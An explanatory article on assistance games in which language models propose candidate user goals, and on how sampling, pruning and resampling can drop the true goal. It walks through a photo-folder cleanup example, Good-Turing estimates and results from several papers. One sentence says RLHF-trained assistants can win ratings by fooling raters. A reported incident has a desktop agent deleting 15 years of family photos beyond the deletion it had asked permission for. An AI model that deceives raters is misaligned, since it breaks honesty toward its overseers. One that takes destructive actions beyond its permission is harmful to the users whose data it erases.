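# When an AI assistant's shortlist of possible user goals leaves out the true one

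## An assistant that does not know what its user wants

An AI assistant that answers questions, edits files, writes code or places orders for a user has to estimate the user's goal, because people seldom state their goals in full. One response is to consider several candidate goals, give each a probability, and pick the action that does best on average across them, weighted by probability. In recent systems, a large language model writes these candidates, called goal hypotheses, as ordinary sentences, and the assistant works from the handful it keeps. The true goal is what the user actually wants. The assistant cannot observe it directly, and it may not be among the hypotheses kept.

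The theory behind these systems is the assistance game, a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward a goal that only the person knows. Fern and colleagues published an early version in 2014 that treated the person as part of the machine's surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player, and research on language-based assistants now builds on that version.

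### Two players, one reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot, where "robot" covers any artificial assistant. The definition includes the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state once both have acted, and a set of reward parameters, Θ. One member of that set, θ, determines how much every outcome is worth. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Both players then act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

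The parameter θ can encode nearly anything a person might want. In a coding task, for example, θ could be the set of tests the finished program has to pass (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, *AssistanceZero*). In the simplest case, θ is a goal, and the reward is 1 in states that satisfy it and 0 elsewhere.

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a machine watches a person and infers what reward their behaviour would maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that adopted this reward as its own would watch someone make coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL the robot's fixed objective is a high reward for the human, whatever that requires. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching the robot, although the game has no explicit rules about teaching or learning.

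In a small example from the same paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human moves first and makes two items in total. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1.00). But a robot that sees two paperclips, and concludes only that θ is above one half, will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the preference is about even and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 in the first move and gains 3.2 in the second. A spoken request is also an action that carries information about the goal.

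Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant way of training chat assistants, in which people rate responses and the assistant is trained to produce ones that rate well. An assistant trained this way can get good ratings by fooling the raters, and it has little reason to ask a clarifying question when each response is scored on its own. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the real θ rather than on anyone's rating, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving people and has a reason to resolve its uncertainty.

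*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes solving such games exactly as intractable in general. Efficient methods with guarantees are only now appearing for special cases, such as the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. A structural result from 2016 matters more here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always some optimal pair of strategies in which behaviour depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. To play optimally, the robot therefore needs the conversation's history only to form that belief, and any mistake in the belief can affect its choices.

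### Beliefs about goals

A belief, in this technical sense, is a set of possibilities with probabilities that add up to 1. The prior is the belief before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the simplest way to get from the prior to the posterior, which is to set the probability of each possibility that contradicts the evidence to zero and multiply the other probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

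Most evidence about goals contradicts nothing outright. It fits some goals better than others, and Bayes' rule covers this case with a likelihood, the probability that a user with a given goal would have said or done what this user just said or did:

posterior of a goal = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all goals)

The support of a belief is the set of goals to which the belief gives more than zero probability. A goal with a probability of 0.001 still counts for a little in every calculation, while a goal outside the support does not count at all.

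An assistant can also miss a goal that is among its candidates if it gives that goal a low prior probability. Lazarski and Fisac describe a block-building task with two possible target shapes. At one point the human can put a block at the side or on top. Someone building the first shape would only choose the side, while either move is equally good for the second. A robot that models the human as working alone therefore treats a side placement as twice as likely under the first shape, and a prior of b for that shape becomes a posterior of 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.25, the posterior is 0.4, and the robot goes on to complete the second shape. Whenever b starts below one third, a human who wants the first shape has no move that prevents the robot from building the second. Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what those moves reveal. In the class of games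 they analyse, that robot identifies the goal in one step, provided the goal is among its candidates.

Besides acting or doing nothing, an uncertain assistant can defer, which means telling the user what it plans to do and letting the user permit or stop it. A separate model, the off-switch game, isolates this choice. An assistant can also ask a question before it has a plan. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called REVOIR that decides between asking and acting by comparing their expected results, after subtracting the burden on the user of reading and answering. To estimate what a question is worth, REVOIR draws a goal from its own belief, simulates the answer a user with that goal would give, and works out how much better it could then act. Its estimate of what the user might reveal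 therefore depends on which goals its belief already contains.

### Who writes the list

For most of the history of assistance games, a researcher wrote down Θ, the set of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues count about ten or fewer possible goals in earlier experiments, which were set in small grid worlds and had goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A system that includes a language model may work this way too. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that infers a person's goal from movements and spoken instructions together, using a language model to estimate how probable an instruction is under a given plan. The possible goals come from a fixed list, which in one of the two test domains consists of four coloured gems, all equally likely at the outset.

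An assistant can handle a huge number of possible goals when its designers decide in advance what form a goal can take. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, and it helped people build houses that had not appeared in its training. The designers did not have to list the houses because every goal was an arrangement of ten block types in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid.

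Conversation has no fixed set of possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant whose user starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, rules out dairy in answer to the assistant's question, and later names particular brands. No designer could list every shopping cart that conversation might lead to, and a list that was adequate after the first message would be out of date by the third.

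A language model is an attractive substitute for the designer because its training text covers so many of the reasons people ask for things. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) argues that a model, unlike a hand-written set of hypotheses, can generate plausible candidates for a situation that nobody set out in advance. Having a model propose goals can also save time. Checking every conceivable goal against the evidence takes too long when there are very many, so *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes sampling plausible goals first and applying Bayes' rule only to those. The goals in that study were English words, which a simple statistical model of letter sequences could propose.

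Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same idea to goals in natural language. In their method, REVOIR, a language model proposes a small set of goals (five in a question-answering test) and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' hidden preferences when its prompt included example users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

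### The open-universe assistance game

Ma and colleagues also formally define this setting. An open-universe assistance game keeps the players, actions and shared reward of CIRL but replaces the single fixed θ with a set of preferences whose number and content can vary over time. The state of the game at time t consists of the state of the environment and the current preference set {θ_t^i}. The transition rule gives probabilities for the next environment state and the next preference set. When the preferences are goals, the reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. In the cake example, "no dairy" joins the set partway through, and goals leave it once the matching items are in the cart. Exact inference in such a game is intractable, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with GOOD, a method that relies on language-model calls.

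In this definition, the user's set of goals grows and shrinks as the user acquires new goals and abandons old ones. The assistant's retained set of goal hypotheses changes when the language model produces a new guess or the assistant discards an old one to keep the set small. The assistant can therefore discard the user's goal even if that goal never changes.

Counting satisfied goals gives every goal the same weight. A cart that breaks the "no dairy" rule scores one point less than a perfect cart, whether the rule reflects taste or a dangerous allergy. The numerical rewards of CIRL work better when one mistake is far worse than another, and a single unchanging goal is enough to show the difficulty.

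### Cleaning up a photo folder

A user says "clean up my photo folder", and the assistant considers deleting the blurred and duplicate pictures. The user could have any of four goals, and deletion has a different payoff under each, measured in arbitrary units. Doing nothing has a payoff of 0.

| Goal | Probability | Payoff of deleting | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up storage | 0.40 | +10 | +4.0 |
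| Tidy the albums for sharing | 0.30 | +6 | +1.8 |
| Remove poor pictures | 0.25 | +8 | +2.0 |
| Keep every original as evidence for an insurance claim | 0.05 | −100 | −5.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +2.8 |

The fourth goal fits the request as well as the others. Someone with a water-damaged ceiling may well want to put the folder in order before the insurer sees it but keep all nine near-identical photos of the ceiling.

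Deletion is worth 2.8 on average, so an assistant that could only delete or do nothing would delete. But the average would fall to zero if the probability of the insurance goal rose only slightly, from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent, and the other three probabilities shrank in proportion.

The assistant updates these probabilities on new evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose the user adds that the laptop keeps warning about a full disk, and that a user who wants storage would mention this half the time, while a user with any other goal would mention it one time in ten. The probability of the storage goal then rises from 0.40 to 0.77, and that of the insurance goal falls to 0.02. Deletion is now worth about 7.2 on average. The insurance goal remains in the support, so a later remark about the ceiling could still raise its probability.

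The payoff of −100 is invented, but such losses do happen. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that the agent ran a delete command on a folder it took to be empty and erased 15 years of family photographs, which Davidov recovered only through an iCloud restore feature. The agent had asked for permission only to delete temporary Office files, according to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*. The loss came from a scripting error rather than a misread goal, so the case shows how harmful a wrong deletion can be, but not how often assistants misjudge what people want.

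The example also assumes that the language model's proposal distribution, meaning the probabilities with which it generates each goal hypothesis in a given context, matches the table exactly. The storage goal makes up 40 per cent of its proposals, and the insurance goal, held by the one user in twenty with a claim to file, makes up 5 per cent. This assumption is generous, because a real model may generate some goals far more or less often than users hold them. Under it, any problem that follows comes from the shortness of the list.

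An assistant that keeps a few of these proposals may well end up with only the first three goals. What changes if the fourth is missing?

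## How assistants build and shorten a list of goals

If the assistant keeps only the first three goals, it divides the missing 5 per cent among them in proportion, so that their probabilities still add up to 1. The probability of storage rises to 0.42, tidying to 0.32 and removing poor pictures to 0.26. Deletion now appears to be worth 8.2 on average instead of 2.8, and it does no harm under any goal the assistant is still considering.

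An assistant's retained set is the set of goal hypotheses it still holds after sampling, ranking and pruning. Truncation is any step that leaves a hypothesis out of that set and so gives it a probability of zero. The insurance goal could be left out in four ways.

| Type of truncation | What happens in the photo example |
|---|---|
| The model never generates the goal | The assistant asks for candidates, and all of them concern storage, tidying or picture quality |
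| A limit on number cuts it | The assistant ranks four goals and keeps the top three |
| Its score is below a threshold | The assistant discards every goal with a probability under 0.10 |
| Resampling loses it | The assistant redraws its list at random, favouring probable goals, and never draws this one |

A designer who keeps logs can find a goal that a limit, a threshold or resampling removed, but the logs won't contain a goal that the model never generated. Most real systems combine several of these steps, partly because each extra hypothesis takes more computation.

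### A list written once

In the simplest design, a language model lists possible goals only once, at the start. LAIP, the method in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, is an example. Before the observed person does anything, the model writes a list of hypotheses about what that person wants and gives each a prior probability. At every later step, it estimates how likely various actions would be under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities once the person has acted. In the experiments, the request specified 20 hypotheses, so the model never wrote down a twenty-first. A longer list would require more model calls, since the full method uses a separate call for each hypothesis at each step.

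The updating works well when the list contains the right answer. In one experiment, a person walks through a food court towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one, passing up a Mexican one. LAIP gave 48 per cent of its final probability to the correct ranking (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican), compared with about 1 per cent when the same language model estimated the probabilities directly. But there are only six ways to rank three restaurants, so a list of 20 can cover them all.

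A second scenario has no such natural limit. Carol wants to book a restaurant for a surprise party and has to work out what her colleague Alice likes from four of Alice's meals. LAIP put 37 per cent of its probability on Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real favourites, although Alice ordered Thai food only once and never Indian. The 20 hypotheses include traits such as being picky or having a sweet tooth, and eight national or regional cuisines, but not Korean, Vietnamese or Ethiopian. If Alice had loved Korean food most, her choices would have raised the probability of something else on the list, perhaps "spicy food fanatic". The last hypothesis, which finished with about 6 per cent, is that her favourite is a cuisine "completely unexpected and unknown". It allows for an unlisted cuisine but does not help Carol choose a restaurant.

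### A tree of hypotheses

A household robot has to guess where objects are as well as what its user wants. If someone asks it to "prepare the kitchen for a party", it has to decide which objects matter and where they should go, and find any that are shut away in cupboards. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for this problem that uses a language model to supply the possibilities and a conventional search algorithm to choose the actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in a world that the decision-maker can see only in part.

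The language model builds its hypotheses as a tree with three levels:

1. It proposes combinations of objects that might satisfy the instruction, with a confidence score for each combination.
2. For every object in a combination, it chooses a destination.
3. For every object that the robot cannot see, it proposes possible current locations, each with its own confidence score.

A path from the top of the tree to the bottom is one complete hypothesis about the goal and the state of the kitchen. The planner multiplies the confidence scores along each path to get its weight, then scales all the weights to add up to 1. In an invented example, the model gives 0.9 to "cups and crisps" and 0.1 to "plates and napkins". Only the cups are out of sight, and the model gives 0.8 to the cabinet and 0.2 to the dishwasher as their location. The weights are 0.72 for "cups and crisps" with the cups in the cabinet,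 0.18 for the same goal with the cups in the dishwasher, and 0.10 for "plates and napkins".

After each action, the planner removes every hypothesis that conflicts with what the robot observes. If the cabinet turns out to contain no cups, the planner removes the hypothesis with a weight of 0.72, which leaves a total weight of 0.28. The planner requests new hypotheses when the remaining weight falls below a threshold, and Tang and colleagues give 0.3 as an example. In this case, it would build a new tree using the full history of actions and observations, and give the new hypotheses the missing 0.72. If 0.35 had remained, the planner would have kept the old list. The trigger depends on what the robot observes in the kitchen, so a hypothesis that is wrong about what the user wants can stay on the list as long as it is right about what the cupboards contain.

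Before the filter starts, the prompt limits the model to ten objects of interest, a fixed number of combinations and four objects per combination. It also requires each object to have the same destination in every combination in a round. If the model puts the cups on the breakfast bar in one combination, it has to put them there in any other that includes them. If the user wanted the cups on the coffee station, none of the hypotheses in that round would contain the user's goal, however many combinations the prompt allowed.

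The robot has some protection against such losses because each new prompt lists the objects already in the right place and the arrangements that have failed. It can complete a six-object goal in stages and try again after a wrong guess, but an assistant that has deleted the insurance photos may not get a second attempt.

Tang and colleagues tested the planner on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens. Each kitchen had up to 20 objects and up to 40 surfaces and storage spaces, up to 29 of which were closed at the start. A third of the tasks required moving two objects, a third three, and a third between four and eight. ReAct and Reflexion, two methods in which a language model picks each action directly, succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on tasks with three or more objects. More detailed prompts raised this to about 40 per cent. The full planner beat all of these versions on success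 rate and total reward.

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. With only the most likely hypothesis, performance fell substantially, and the planner could not recover when that hypothesis was wrong. Performance was even worse with a flat list, which the model wrote in one go instead of building the tree. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model hallucinating poor hypotheses. A longer list is therefore not necessarily safer, because the extra entries can fill the planner's belief with goals that no user has.

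A comparison with LLM-MCTS, an earlier planner, bears more directly on omission. LLM-MCTS works with a set of objects fixed in advance, so, as Tang and colleagues point out, it can never complete a task whose target objects lie outside that set. The experiment does not measure how much this restriction matters, because LLM-MCTS exceeded the ten-minute planning limit on every task and would have failed even with a complete set.

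The way the researchers made the tasks also limits what we can learn about unusual goals from the success rates. According to the appendix to *Tru-POMDP*, the language model GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous instructions, suggested up to four plausible destinations for each relevant object and listed the combinations that would count as correct. The planner then used GPT-4.1, from the same company, to guess those goals. A test built this way is unlikely to include goals that a language model would seldom think of, such as keeping nine near-identical photos of a ceiling.

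### Comparing goals two at a time

GOOD, the method Ma and colleagues designed for open-ended conversation, revises its list of hypotheses as the conversation goes on. Each hypothesis contains up to eight wants, such as "vanilla cake for twelve" and "no dairy". The list starts with one placeholder, "Baseline", which stands for any other goal and always stays on the list. After each round, a language model reads the conversation and the current hypotheses and writes a couple of new ones, which may include wants the user has not mentioned. The model may also delete hypotheses that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or very repetitive.

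To rank the hypotheses, GOOD takes a random 30 per cent of all possible pairs and asks a language model which hypothesis in each pair better represents what the user wants. GOOD adds two points to the winner's win score and two to the loser's loss score. If the model judges both equally likely, GOOD adds a smaller amount to each win score, and if it judges both equally unlikely, GOOD adds a smaller amount to each loss score.

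GOOD then turns these scores into an estimate of how often the hypothesis would win if the comparisons went on indefinitely. It uses a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a proportion, with two parameters:

α = win score + 1, β = loss score + 1

mean = α ÷ (α + β)

variance = αβ ÷ [(α + β)² × (α + β + 1)]

Before any comparison, a hypothesis has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.083. It counts as certain enough to act on when its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Two clear wins and no losses give a mean of 0.83, which is too low. Three clear wins give a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012, which is enough. After one clear loss, a hypothesis needs eight clear wins. Ma and colleagues chose these thresholds after trying several settings on one simulated shopper, and they suggest users adjust them to the risks of their domain.

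In the photo example, the four goals and the placeholder make ten possible pairs, so GOOD would compare three of them in a round. The insurance goal has a one-in-six chance of being in none of those three pairs, which would leave its mean at 0.5. It would then fall short of the threshold because of the random draw, regardless of how the model would have compared it with the others.

Falling short in this way is a mild form of truncation, because GOOD still passes the hypothesis, marked as uncertain, to its action module, the language model that decides what to do next. The action module is instructed to act only on goals marked as certain, but it may talk to the user about the others. The insurance goal could still lead it to ask, "Do you need any of these pictures for a record?" A simpler version of GOOD passes on only the single most likely hypothesis, which would leave out the insurance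 goal.

Removal is harsher, because GOOD drops a hypothesis once its losses reach 5, and three clear losses are enough. Over a few rounds, a model might compare the insurance goal with storage, tidying and removing poor pictures, and correctly judge it less likely each time. Together, those judgements would take the goal off the list. The comparisons measure only which goal is more likely, so the loss of 100 that makes this goal important doesn't affect its score. GOOD also clears its entire list if the conversation becomes too long for the model to handle.

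Keeping a list seems to help in ordinary use. Ma and colleagues had people rate a small set of results from simulated conversations. Shopping carts chosen by a model that read the whole conversation without keeping a list scored 65 per cent on average, while carts from the two versions of GOOD scored 75 and 77 per cent. On household robot tasks, the model without a list scored 44 per cent and the two versions of GOOD scored 63 and 62 per cent. The version that acts on a single hypothesis did about as well as the one that also shows its uncertain goals. Average ratings on everyday tasks may not reflect the harm of dropping a goal that is rare but important.

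### When the right answer is missing

Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step alone, on 30 multiple-choice questions. In the first version, a model rephrased each of the five answer choices four times, producing 20 candidates for each question, four of them correct. The pairwise method ranked a correct candidate first every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability distribution over the candidates, picked out a correct one between 56 and 63 per cent of the time.

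In the second version, a model generated ten candidate answers from the question alone, with no guarantee that the correct one was among them. The pairwise method, which had led by nearly 40 points, fell to 33 per cent, about the same as the other ranking methods, which scored between 27 and 34 per cent.

Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the generated lists contained the correct answer, so the experiment does not establish how much of the 67-point drop came from missing answers. At least a third of the lists must have included the correct answer, because a ranking method can succeed only when it is on the list, but the true share could be much higher. If it was 60 per cent, for instance, omission would account for 40 points of the drop, and the rest would come from ranking errors on lists that did include the answer.

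Ranking errors are a plausible cause because the second test is harder in other ways. In the first, four of the 20 candidates were correct, and the wrong ones came from the question's own answer choices. In the second, the wrong candidates were answers plausible enough for a model to generate. Models that answered without a list of candidates got only 37 per cent right, so the questions are difficult without the choices. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to check each list for the correct answer and score the ranking only on the lists that contain it.

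The test shows that even an excellent ranking method does little to prevent errors when a model has to generate the candidate goals itself. A system's accuracy on a prepared list is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do in a conversation.

### Losing a goal by resampling

The remaining type of truncation comes from particle filters, also known as sequential Monte Carlo methods. A particle filter represents a belief by a limited number of weighted hypotheses, called particles, and updates the weights as evidence arrives. After a while, most of the weight tends to collect on one or two particles, and the computer wastes its effort on the rest. The usual fix is resampling, which draws a new set at random from the old one, with replacement, picking each hypothesis with a probability equal to its weight. The new set contains several copies of the high-weight hypotheses and often leaves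 out low-weight ones.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called thought tracing, which follows what a character in a text believes and wants. A language model writes four hypotheses in ordinary sentences. At each step, it extends every hypothesis to fit the latest events and rates how likely the character's action would be if that hypothesis were true, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The method then converts these ratings into weights.

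Thought tracing resamples when the effective sample size is low. This is a measure of how many hypotheses carry substantial weight, usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four equal weights give 4, and a single hypothesis with all the weight gives 1. In the photo example, the user's remark about the full disk left the four goals with probabilities of about 0.77, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.02, so the effective sample size is 1.6. An assistant that resampled below 2 would now redraw its four hypotheses. The insurance goal would have about a 2 per cent chance at each draw, so it would probably disappear, even though nothing the user said had ruled it out.

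If the surviving hypotheses become too similarly worded, thought tracing paraphrases them. This varies the wording but does not add a different goal.

Kim and colleagues found a weakness in how the models generated goals. In one set of stories, a person searches a home for an object and keeps coming across the same other object without picking it up. The models tended to suggest that the person was looking for this other object, but someone who repeatedly sees an object and carries on searching probably wants something else. If all four hypotheses share this mistake, the correct goal is not among them, and weighting them cannot recover it.

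The scores on these stories fit that diagnosis. With thought tracing, all four language models tested did better on questions about what the person believed and worse on questions about the person's goal. On the goal questions, GPT-4o fell from 39.8 to 37.8 per cent and Llama 3.3 from 42.9 to 27.6 per cent. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, thought tracing helped two of them on goals and hurt the other two. These figures do not show whether the true goal was missing from the list or was listed but badly weighted.

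### A game in which every goal can be counted

Without a full list of possible goals, it is hard to tell how often a short list leaves out the right one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* uses a guessing game that has a full list. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the English word being spelled. Depending on the blocks, there are between 145 and 807 possible words, so a computer can consider them all and compare the result with that of a short list.

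The short-list method, open-ended SIPS, is a particle filter that holds at most N words. After each move it does the following:

1. It proposes N new words that would complete what is on the table. The proposals come from a statistical model of letter sequences, called an n-gram model.
2. It gives each new word a weight, and updates the weights of the old words according to how well they explain the latest move.
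3. It resamples the combined collection down to N and merges any duplicates.

Suppose the blocks already spell "ink", so the method proposes "pink". The person then puts a "t" on top of the "p". Someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to do that, so the weight of "pink" drops sharply and resampling usually removes it.

The weight of a new word has two parts:

weight = (prior × probability of the observed moves if this is the word) ÷ (probability of proposing this word)

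The division corrects for the n-gram model's biases. If the model proposes a word half as often as it should, the word gets twice the weight whenever it appears. Over many runs, the lower frequency and the higher weight balance out. In a single run, the division can't correct for a word the model hasn't proposed, because that word has no weight.

The researchers ran the method with N set to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 and recorded the probability it gave the true word. The table shows the results for the faster of two planning settings, with exact Bayesian inference over all the words for comparison.

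| Words held (N) | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.173 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| All possible words | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |

On average, a list of two words does as well as a list of 50, and both do slightly better than considering every word. This is probably because the n-gram model favours words that complete the stacks on the table, and the answer was one of those words in most of the 16 scenarios. The result is an argument for short lists, which are also far quicker to process.

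With two words, the standard deviation across runs is larger than the average, so some runs give the true word a high probability while many others give it little or none. With 50 words, the runs mostly agree. This variation matters because a user who asks an assistant to clean up a folder gets only one run and can't average over a hundred, as a researcher can.

The game also shows what happens when the proposals seldom produce the true goal. In four scenarios the answer was a long or uncommon word ("aft", "chump", "wizard" or "banish"). The researchers designed the moves for "chump" to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth move, but open-ended SIPS with two words largely missed it until the twelfth and last move.

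The short list fell behind exact inference because the n-gram model rarely proposed "chump". The word's low prior probability cannot explain the difference, because exact inference started from the same prior. Most of the human players did not think of "chump" until the last move either, and across the experiment people's guesses most closely resembled those of the two-word version. Open-ended SIPS could still find the word at the end because it proposes new candidates after every move, whereas LAIP writes its list before the first move and could not have added the word later.

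## How likely a sampled list is to miss the true goal

GOOD's ranking test did not measure how often a generated list omits the right answer. Elementary probability gives that rate for one simple way of making a list. In this method, the assistant sends the same prompt to the language model k times, without including earlier replies. Each reply contains one goal hypothesis, and the assistant keeps every distinct goal.

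Let q be the probability that a single reply contains a particular goal. The probability that a reply does not contain it is 1 − q, and because the replies are independent, these probabilities multiply:

probability that the goal is absent from k samples = (1 − q)^k

The insurance goal in the photo example has a q of 0.05, so the probability that 20 samples all miss it is 0.95^20, or 0.36. To include it with at least 95 per cent probability, the assistant needs 0.95^k to be at most 0.05. This requires k to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the assistant needs 59 samples.

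| Share of the model's proposals (q) | Chance of absence from 5 samples | Chance of absence from 20 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (free up storage) | 0.08 | Under 0.001 | 6 |
| 0.25 (remove poor pictures) | 0.24 | 0.003 | 11 |
| 0.05 (insurance claim) | 0.77 | 0.36 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 2,995 |

Getting a rare goal onto the list takes roughly 3/q samples. Preference tuning can lower q for unusual goals, which increases the number of samples needed.

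Across all users, the chance that 20 samples omit the true goal is about 1.9 per cent. But almost all of that risk falls on the one user in twenty with an insurance claim, who is also the only user for whom deletion causes a loss of 100.

All this assumes that the assistant keeps every goal it samples. If it keeps only the three most frequent, it will usually drop the insurance goal, which is the fourth most common. Drawing more samples makes this more likely, because the ranking becomes more accurate. In 20 samples, the insurance goal may occasionally reach the top three by luck. In 1,000 samples, it will appear about 50 times and the third most common goal about 250 times, so the assistant is practically certain to drop it.

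### Estimating what the model has not yet proposed

The formula requires a value for q, which nobody knows for a goal that has not appeared. A designer can still estimate the missing mass, the total probability, under the proposal distribution, of all the goals not yet sampled. The usual tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre:

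estimated missing mass = number of goals seen exactly once ÷ number of samples

Suppose that 20 sampled goals for a request about a photo folder include storage eight times, tidying five times and removing poor pictures four times. Making a slideshow, deleting pictures of a former partner and sorting by date appear once each. Because three of the 20 samples are goals that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next sample is a goal not yet on the list is 3 ÷ 20, or about 15 per cent.

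If we set aside one of the 20 samples, its goal will be missing from the other 19 only if that goal was a singleton, so the share of singletons indicates how often a new draw brings a new goal. A goal with probability p appears exactly once in k samples with probability k × p × (1 − p)^(k−1). Dividing by k and adding up over all goals gives the expected share of singletons, the sum of p(1 − p)^(k−1), which is also the expected missing mass after k − 1 samples. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, uses the same identity for the words that can follow a given text.

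The same counts give a rough estimate of the total number of goals. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of different goals or answers seen by the sample size, then divide by the sample size minus the number seen only once. Here that is 6 × 20 ÷ 17, or about seven, which suggests that the sample missed one goal. The true number could be much higher if the missing 15 per cent consists of many rare goals.

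An estimate from 20 samples is also unreliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) for N samples. For 20 samples and 95 per cent confidence, this bound is 1.18, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 2,600 samples. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

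The four-goal photo example shows that the estimate can be right on average but wrong for most lists. In about 35 per cent of 20-sample lists, the insurance goal is absent and there are no singletons, so the estimate is zero although the missing mass is 5 per cent. In about 38 per cent, the insurance goal appears exactly once, so the estimate is at least 5 per cent although usually nothing is missing. These errors nearly cancel over many lists, but an assistant has only one list for each request.

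The count also depends on which sentences are treated as the same goal. If two of the eight storage proposals read "make room on the disk" and "stop the low-space warning", and the designer counted them as separate goals, the number of singletons would rise from three to five and the estimate from 0.15 to 0.25. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving paraphrases separate makes the estimate an upper bound on what is new. McCabe and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other. Grouping too freely has the opposite effect, since a judge that merged "tidy the albums" with "put the folder in order for the insurer" would hide the goal that matters most.

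Even when samples are grouped correctly, ten of them often miss a meaning. McCabe and colleagues consider a case where the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09, and ten samples miss one of the five on average. They also tested five language models on four sets of questions, using 100 samples to approximate the truth. Uncertainty estimates from ten samples were too low on average, and a correction for unseen meanings reduced the error for every model on every set.

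### When the user's goal is outside the model's range

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the language model's next sample will be a goal not yet on the list. This equals the probability that the list omits this user's goal only if the model generates each goal as often as users hold it, as the photo example has assumed so far.

Suppose instead that the model generates the insurance goal only 1 per cent of the time, although 5 per cent of users still have it. The expected missing mass after 20 samples falls from 1.9 to 0.9 per cent, so the list looks more complete, but the chance that it omits a user's goal rises from 1.9 to 4.2 per cent. If the model never generated the insurance goal, the list would omit the goal of every user with an insurance claim, even though the missing mass would be close to zero.

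*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for ambiguous questions. It defines world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question allows, and model ambiguity as the number of those answers a particular model can produce. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model knew only the later film, a thousand samples could all give Johansson. There would be no singletons, so the estimated missing mass would be zero.

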